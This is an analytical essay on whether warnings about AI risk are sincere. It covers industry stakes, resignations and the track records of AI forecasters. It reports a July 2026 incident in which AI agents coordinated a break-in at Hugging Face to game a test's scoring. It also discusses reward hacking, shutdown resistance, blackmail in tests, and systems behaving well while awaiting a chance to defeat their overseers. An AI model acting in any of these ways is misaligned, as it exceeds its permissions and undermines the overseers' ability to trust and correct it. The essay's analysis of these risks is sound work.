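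Critics suggest three motives for AI companies to warn about AI risk, and they don't fit together easily. A company may want to impress investors by presenting the danger as proof that its technology is powerful. It may want to distract politicians in the hope of facing fewer rules. Or it may want regulatory capture, meaning more rules of a kind that protect established firms from competitors. The last two motives are compatible only if the company wants strict licences for future systems and no rules on present harms. That is possible, but someone who makes the charge should say which laws the company supported and whom they would have hurt.

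### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered in October 2026 that all these stories are "clearly false" and gave three arguments.

First, he argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites the worried answers to the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents he says were mostly academics, along with Hinton, Bengio and several people who left AI companies to campaign.

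This is good evidence that companies did not invent the worry. It doesn't show that outsiders are "just as" worried, because Alexander doesn't compare the academics' answers with those of company staff. Field and colleagues found that university researchers are more sceptical than company staff about explosive progress. Alexander also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but this was true of Hinton only after he left Google.

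A larger gap in the argument is that a company could spread Hinton's honest warnings because they happen to be useful, just as another might circulate a sincere sceptic's article. The survey therefore refutes the claim that the alarm is fake, but not Kayser-Bril's preferred version, in which executives used an existing fear.

Alexander's second argument is that the executives were giving these warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a long written debate on the subject in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. Musk talked about "summoning the demon" in 2014 and later gave $10 million for AI safety research. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and asked governments to regulate it.

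Old statements like these help test whether alarm is sincere, much as the archives helped test the tobacco industry's doubt, because they show what people said before they stood to gain from saying it. They match what the same people said later, whereas Exxon's old papers contradicted its later public claims. The evidence of sincerity is strongest for Amodei, who had nothing to gain in 2013. It is weaker for Musk, who had already invested in the AI company DeepMind, and for Altman, because the gap was only ten months and he was then running a firm that invested in start-ups.

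People who were sincere in 2013 could still exaggerate in 2026, but their earlier sincerity means critics would need evidence that the warnings grew or shrank when it suited the business. Alexander's own history of OpenAI also shows that a company's aims may differ from those of the people in it. He quotes Page Hedley, an adviser who recalled presenting a plan to avoid an arms race between laboratories. Hedley said Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

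Alexander's third argument is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". A car maker that announced its cars might kill everyone would expect lawsuits and a ban. The midterms offer some support for this. Two thirds of voters in the exit poll that NDTV Profit cites thought AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Concerns about jobs and electricity bills contributed a lot to these results, so they can't be attributed to the warnings alone. Kayser-Bril's remark about the nuclear industry also supports Alexander's argument, because if frightening people were a good way to escape regulation, other dangerous industries would presumably have tried it.

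But investors don't seem to have been deterred. The Campaign Legal Center values both OpenAI and Anthropic at close to a trillion dollars, after years of public warnings from their leaders. A strategy can also be good for a company one year and disastrous the next, and executives sometimes choose bad ones. This is the weakest of the three arguments. Alexander is right that the simple version of the plot is false, but he hasn't ruled out that some executives say what they believe more loudly when it helps them.

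### Who gains from which answer

In the tobacco dispute, the one large source of money backed a single side, whereas almost every prominent participant in the AI dispute gains something from being believed.

| Who | What they have at stake | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and founders of AI companies | Shares that grow with the company | Mostly reassurance, though a warning may impress investors |
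| Andreessen Horowitz | Investments across the AI industry | Light regulation |
| Anthropic | Its growth, and a reputation for being careful | Concern about the technology and trust in the company |
| Safety researchers on charitable grants | Grants from donors who fear a catastrophe | Alarm |
| Academics with company grants | Future grants | Whatever suits that company |
| LeCun | His own AI company | Doubt about language models |

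Critics of the worried camp mention philanthropy most. O'Sullivan describes how donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, paid for AI safety research and helped place its supporters in universities and government. He thinks young researchers follow the money and prestige. Even if everyone is honest, a charity that funds people who are already worried could tilt the field as the company does in Holman and Bruner's model.

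The size of the effect is hard to judge. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, claimed that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" was turning people against the technology. That figure comes from an opponent, and O'Sullivan gives no total. A donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe also has less money at stake than a cigarette maker, because he loses none if the danger turns out to be imaginary. He may be embarrassed, and the people he employs may lose their jobs, so the bias is real but probably weaker.

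LeCun's position is a good test of whether people apply the marker evenly. Alexander mentions in brackets that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and "says he isn't worried". The company is developing an alternative to language models, so LeCun gains if investors think language models are a dead end. But he dismissed fears of an AI takeover for years before he founded it. If early statements clear Amodei of inventing his views to suit his company, they also clear LeCun, though a little less completely, because he made many of his while working for Facebook, later Meta.

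Brockman is a harder case. He signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump in September 2026 while his $25 million was helping candidates who opposed restrictions on AI. Charlie Blaettler, whose group campaigns against Leading the Future, told Reuters that such leaders only "pay lip service to regulation". Brockman had written in 2025 that supporting AI does not mean opposing regulation. One can consistently want a weak national law and voluntary audits, so this differs from telling customers a product is safe while telling colleagues it kills. Still, his donations are a better guide than his signature to the laws he wants.

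### What a resignation costs

When everyone has a stake, seeing someone give theirs up is more informative. Three well-known people have left AI companies and warned about the dangers of AI.

Hinton was 75, wealthy and already famous when he left Google, so losing his salary probably mattered less to him than it would have to a younger researcher. His resignation is better evidence that he wanted to speak freely than of how strongly he believed what he then said.

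Daniel Kokotajlo risked much more. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though Astral Codex Ten reports that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares, but he couldn't have counted on that then. He now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent.

The refusal is a costly signal because it would cost someone pretending to believe in the risk more than it would cost a sincere believer. Suppose money is worth something only to a person who survives to spend it. Giving up $2 million is then an expected loss of $400,000 (0.2 × $2 million) for someone who puts the risk at 80 per cent, and $1.98 million (0.99 × $2 million) for someone who privately puts it at 1 per cent. Pretending would therefore cost about five times as much. The real difference is smaller,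 because a believer could sell his shares and enjoy the money before any catastrophe.

Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. He wrote that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". According to Obsolete, his message had more than 100 million views in a day. Attention like that can lead to a book or a new job, but few people would expect those rewards to be worth millions.

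These resignations are strong evidence against the version of the manufactured-alarm charge in which the warnings are only a sales pitch. People who gave up their shares would have had no reason to keep repeating a sales pitch. Coxon's statement is also first-hand testimony about what his colleagues believed, from someone who no longer had to please them.

Resignations by AI researchers don't show that the danger is real. Hundreds of people resigned from good careers to follow prophets who were wrong about the end of the world. Resignations also give a lopsided picture of what AI researchers think, because a researcher who thinks AI is safe has no reason to leave a well-paid job building it, and newspapers don't report on people who stay. The nearest equivalent for a sceptic would be a safety researcher who lives on charitable grants, concludes that the risk is small, and says so knowing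 that the grants may stop. Someone who wants to weigh the two camps fairly should look for such people before counting the resignations.

### When money points both ways

In the earlier invented example, learning that a dissenter took industry money doubled the odds that they were insincere, because insincere dissenters were twice as likely to take it. In the AI dispute, sincere and insincere participants must differ much less in how often they have something to gain from their position. If 95 per cent of the insincere participants and 85 per cent of the sincere ones do, learning that someone has a stake multiplies the odds of insincerity by only 95/85, or about 1.1, which is too small a change to be of much use.

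Speaking against one's own interest is rarer than speaking for it, and is stronger evidence of sincerity. If 10% of sincere participants do it but only 1% of insincere ones do, seeing someone do it multiplies the odds that they are sincere by ten. The OpenAI employees who objected to their president's donation are a modest example, since lighter regulation might have made their shares more valuable. An Anthropic researcher who publicly argued that the company exaggerates the danger would be another.

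Knowing who paid is more useful for judging a campaign than for judging a person. Someone who sees a video about Chinese AI and learns that Build American AI paid for it knows why the video exists, and can reasonably ignore it. With a scientist, it helps to ask which claims bear on his financial interests. LeCun's company is a reason to check his claims about the limits of language models, and Amodei's is a reason to check his claims about which rules would be too strict. An outsider can't learn from either man's shares whether people could control a machine cleverer than themselves.

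## Which side's forecasts about AI have held up?

Funding is a poor guide to whom to believe about AI. Goldman thought track records might be better, and people have now been making AI forecasts with specific dates for long enough to be judged on them. Many of these forecasts are about capabilities, or what AI systems will be able to do. Others are about behaviour, such as whether systems will deceive people or act without permission, and a few are about catastrophe. Someone can be right about one of these and wrong about the others, so each kind of forecast needs a separate track record.

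### Forecasters who expected too little

From June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for four questions about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

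| Question | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters and the AI specialists both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' forecasts were less accurate. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was also lower, at 0.38 per cent against 3 per cent for the specialists. The specialists' better forecasts of progress are not enough to show that they understood AI better or that their extinction estimate deserves more trust.

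Goldman's ratio measures how strong the four results are as evidence. Dividing the specialists' probability by the superforecasters' gives 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the questions were independent, an observer could multiply these ratios to get about 65, a strong reason to prefer the specialists. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that was likely to miss all four. If they amount to a single question, the factor is only between 2 and 4.

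The specialists lost their advantage on other subjects. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the specialists' forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical participant did no better than simply extending the current trend.

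A similar pattern had appeared in forecasting contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, ran on AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. In the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts of progress improved, while the superforecasters kept underestimating it.

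Specialists have kept underestimating AI since then. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 per cent of them in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had solved three between them, so it added only two. The forecast was clearly too low, but a gain of two problems is less dramatic than five years of expected progress in a few weeks.

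Both experts and superforecasters on the panel have since raised their forecasts of AI's importance. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity ranks as an 8 and agriculture as a 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average among people who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. For example, their median date for an AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

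Even so, the panel's forecast may still be too low. It expected the longest tasks AI could do at that success rate to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### Sceptics who gave dates

Yann LeCun has made some of the clearest predictions on the sceptical side. On the Lex Fridman podcast in January 2022, he said that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would fail. Fourteen months later, GPT-4 could answer questions about situations like this.

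In March 2023 LeCun gave a more general argument. Language models produce text one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, then:

chance that an answer of n tokens is correct = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a language model made an average of one fatal error per 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37 per cent of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1 per cent. LeCun concluded that language models could not be fixed without a major redesign. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if a model can never recover from a mistake. Later models often correct their errors, which is one reason they can now finish tasks that take a person hours. LeCun's wider claim, that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, is still open. It has also become harder to test, because the leading models no longer learn from text alone.

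Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has a mixed record. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, he published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He has since said that his main claim was only that more data and computing power alone would not fix false statements and bad reasoning. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring several models about as good as GPT-4, either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no robust fix for made-up answers. He was mostly right, although in December OpenAI announced o3, which was far better at mathematics and programming.

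The economist Bryan Caplan made a forecast that was harder to reinterpret. In January 2023, after ChatGPT had earned a D on one of his midterm exams, he bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that no AI would get As on at least five of his six latest midterms by January 2029. His reason, he wrote in *AI Bet!*, was that at least 95 per cent of new technologies promise far more than they deliver.

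Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and earned an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me", he wrote. He suspected that the exam was in the training data, so he tried a new one for a course he had never taught before. GPT-4 got the highest score in the class, he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. Caplan marked the exam himself and had bet on a low grade, which makes the result more convincing. He hasn't formally lost the bet, and he declined to concede in 2023 because he still saw a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning by luck.

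Caplan changed his mind about exams but later bet against an AI-driven economic upheaval. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out the terms. Karnofsky, who used to run a foundation that pays for AI safety work, wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The bet breaks even if the chance of such an upheaval is 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or about 17 per cent, so Caplan presumably thinks the chance is lower.

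Barnett had been too cautious himself. In 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of a list of AI milestones would occur before 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* reprints the list, which included a score above 80 per cent in every subject of the MMLU exams. Barnett conceded in 2023, before he had formally lost, because he thought he could win only on a technicality.

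In June 2022, Scott Alexander predicted that image generators would soon stop muddling the details of complicated requests. A reader named Vitor replied that this would require something close to human-level AI. They bet on it, agreeing to test the best model available in June 2025, and Alexander won, as he reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. He had first claimed victory within months of making the bet, but had to withdraw the claim.

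### The Marcus–Brundage bet

The most ambitious of these bets is still running. In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges will decide the result. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the tasks, which include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three are much harder: producing Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays and Nobel-quality discoveries, all with little or no human help. Even if AI does the other seven, Brundage needs it to do at least one of these three to win.

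Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, while Marcus will give $2,000, so Brundage needs a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even. Forecasters thought this a poor bet for him. In an early Metaculus poll, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Marcus an average 83 per cent chance of winning. But both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, and the winner only chooses where the loser's money goes. The bet is therefore weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than the odds suggest. It is still a good test of the forecasts, because both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

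Some sceptics now make predictions about the economy. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling discusses a writer called Freddie, who offered to bet that by February 2029 AI would not have caused certain large changes, such as the loss of half the jobs in any official occupational category. Kling gives Freddie about a 60 per cent chance of winning, partly because all his conditions must hold. Even if ten independent conditions were each 95 per cent likely to hold, all ten would hold only about 60 per cent of the time.

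### Forecasts that ran ahead

People who expect rapid progress have also made wrong forecasts. *2025 in AI predictions* checks a collection of predictions with specific dates. In 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. The review rates this as mostly false, though AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have a system that could prove theorems as well as he could by the end of 2025, but it did not. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025. None did, though 60 per cent forecasts should fail two times in five.

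Most of these people were AI enthusiasts rather than campaigners against AI risk. The best test of the worried camp's forecasts is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might automate its own development during 2027, and in one of its two endings AI kills everyone. Unlike most warnings, it included many figures that readers could check.

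In February 2026 Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, compared the scenario with what had happened in 2025 and found that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace. The group later raised its estimate to "more like 75%". The scenario has AI outperforming the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the forecast pace, AI would reach that point after 35 months, in about March 2028, and at 75 per cent after about 31 months, in late 2027.

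So the scenario predicted progress too early, but an error of months or a year is small compared with those of the 2022 superforecasters. Its writers graded it themselves, though they had little reason to choose a grade that made them look wrong. Members of the group also did well in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025, which had 413 entrants. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. The group named only staff who had agreed to it, so anyone who did badly could have stayed off the list. All three overestimated progress on at least one test of programming or research skill.

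Extending the 2025 pace into 2027 leaves out the most important part of the scenario, in which progress accelerates because AI speeds up AI research. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, argued in September 2026 that no such acceleration was visible. Fast progress alone doesn't show acceleration, because if the length of the tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, AI is improving quickly but at a steady rate. In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time would shrink, perhaps to three months and then to two.

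Naam's argument is a fair test of *AI 2027*, which had AI assistants speeding up part of the research by 50 per cent in early 2026. But it isn't decisive, because AI might already be making researchers more productive while the remaining problems get harder, and the two effects could cancel out. The scenario also puts most of the acceleration in 2027.

| Forecaster | Direction of the miss | What happened to the forecaster's view |
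|---|---|---|
| The institute's expert panel | Expected too little | Raised its estimate of AI's importance |
| Caplan | Expected too little | Admitted that he was wrong about exams, still bets against economic upheaval |
| Barnett | Expected too little | Conceded early and now expects faster progress |
| LeCun | Expected too little of language models | Still thinks they are a dead end |
| Kokotajlo | Expected too much | Said in late 2025 that he now expected the main events around 2030 |

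Caplan, Barnett and Kokotajlo all revised their forecasts to fit the evidence, as one hopes sincere forecasters will. LeCun's refusal to revise his is not a sign of bad faith, because his main prediction is about human-level AI, and a model can pass his table test without being human-level.

### Did anyone predict the July attack?

Researchers worried about AI risk had been predicting bad behaviour by AI systems for years. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and resist being switched off. In 2016 Dario Amodei and several colleagues described reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot that loses points for every mess it sees might switch off its camera.

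In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to game a test's scoring. This closely matches reward hacking, on a scale that few people would have imagined in 2016. It fits Omohundro's prediction more loosely. The agents did seize something useful for their goal, but that goal was to do well on a test, not to survive or gain power.

Neither prediction specified a date, a level of ability at which the behaviour should appear, or how common it would be. A claim that some system will someday cheat on some test was almost certain to come true once companies were running thousands of tests. The warnings described a mechanism before anyone had seen it in a powerful system, which deserves credit, but they were too vague for the attack to confirm a particular estimate of the danger.

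The sceptics can also explain the attack. Eight months before it, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares had listed cases in which AI systems blackmailed people in tests, cheated on programming tasks or flattered users, and took them as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answered that all this behaviour is human and rare. They named reward hacking among the most plausible future risks because it had already happened. On their view, the July agents were like students who break into a teacher's office to see the marking scheme.

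If both sides expected systems to cheat on tests, then by Goldman's arithmetic a case of cheating does little to show which side is right. The scale of the attack is harder for the sceptics to explain, since about 700 of the 1,200 agents, or 58 per cent, joined in. But the agents were exchanging messages, so their decisions were not independent, and one unusual test doesn't show how agents behave in ordinary use.

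It also isn't clear why human-like misbehaviour should be reassuring. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept morally similar AI, but many people would object to a superintelligent human who blackmailed and cheated.

Their claim about how AI becomes safe offers a more useful test. They think companies have made language models far more obedient by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them, as engineers did with cars and aircraft. If so, unauthorised actions should become rarer with each generation of agents, for the same amount of work. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such fixes to stop working once a system is strong enough to resist them. Companies could publish the rates of unauthorised actions, and each camp could predict them beforehand.

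### The charge that nothing could refute the warnings

Marc Andreessen, whose firm helps to fund the campaign against AI rules, called the fear of AI catastrophe unscientific in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He asked, "What is the testable hypothesis?" That is a good question, and it applies equally to his own confidence that AI will never turn on people.

Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would get them to behave well, and then claimed that their theory had allowed for both. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour from today's models is weak evidence of what the models want, because companies trained them to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The cookies don't rule out a plot, but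 they consider the suspicion unreasonable without specific evidence of one. Barnett and colleagues now run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, so they have a stake in this question, but anyone can check their reasoning.

The cookie comparison has a weakness, because people know from long experience that very few colleagues are poisoners, whereas nobody has experience of systems more capable than humans. But the complaint about explaining events only afterwards is fair. Someone who says that bad behaviour confirms a theory should also say how much good behaviour would count against it.

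Yudkowsky and Soares' central claim could in principle be refuted if somebody built a superintelligence and people survived. But they want to prevent that experiment, and if they are right, nobody would be left to record the result. A milder claim is harder to test. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent. If people survive, the odds that the first expert had the better estimate fall by only about 10 per cent (0.9 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.9).

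El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, checks each link in the argument for catastrophe against events from 2023 to 2025. He finds no case of AI repeatedly improving itself without human direction, of autonomous strategic awareness, or of lethal misbehaviour that engineers couldn't correct. He concludes that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of one.

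That inference works only if the theory implied that an explosion should have happened by now. I. J. Good's 1965 argument was about a machine already better than people at designing machines, so the years before anyone had built one are weak evidence about it. El Louadi treats the fall in annual MMLU gains, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose, as a sign of diminishing returns. This is misleading because scores were nearing 100 per cent, the maximum, which limited further gains. His review also stops eight months before the July attack, in which agents planned and coordinated a break-in that nobody had asked for.

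The main reply to the charge that warnings about AI can't be tested is that their intermediate steps can be, even if the last one can't. *AI 2027* gave dates and figures, and its authors later published how far off these were, so some warnings can be publicly shown to be wrong. The questions for 2030 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* are weaker tests, because the participants themselves expected the answers to do little to narrow their disagreement.

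Yudkowsky and Soares think such tests will always be weak because engineers can practise only on systems not powerful enough to defeat them, and the methods must then work at the first attempt on one that is. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of system. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but still can't take over the world, and they argue that AI will pass through a similar middle stage in which people can find and correct problems. Steady progress of the kind Naam describes would make that stage longer. The extra time would help less if a system behaved well throughout the stage because it was waiting for a better opportunity, which is what worries Yudkowsky and Soares most.

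### From test scores to extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the people who forecast best in its 2022 tournament were neither more nor less worried than the others. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

This is less surprising when the risk is split into two parts:

chance of catastrophe = chance that sufficiently powerful AI is built × chance of catastrophe if it is

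Accurate forecasts of test scores are evidence only about whether sufficiently powerful AI will be built. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration put the risk at 0.12 per cent by 2100. Suppose they had thought there was a 30 per cent chance of such AI. Their estimate of the risk if it were built must then have been 0.4 per cent. If they became certain that it was coming, their overall estimate would rise only to 0.4 per cent, while the concerned group's was 20 per cent. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous such AI would be, and nobody has a track record of forecasting that. Faster progress could also increase the danger by leaving less time for safety work, but benchmark results don't show by how much.

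Barnett illustrates how little a person's view of AI progress implies about their view of its dangers. He was right about Caplan's exams and admitted that his own early forecasts were too slow, but he also co-wrote one of the harshest critiques of predictions of extinction. Similarly, the institute's superforecasters became more impressed by AI between 2025 and 2026, and about 70 per cent of them still expect its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

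In 2030, when more of the tournament's questions will have answers, the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about extinction from those who don't. A clear difference would be a better reason to trust one group than anything in the record so far, although it would still be based on forecasts of events other than extinction.
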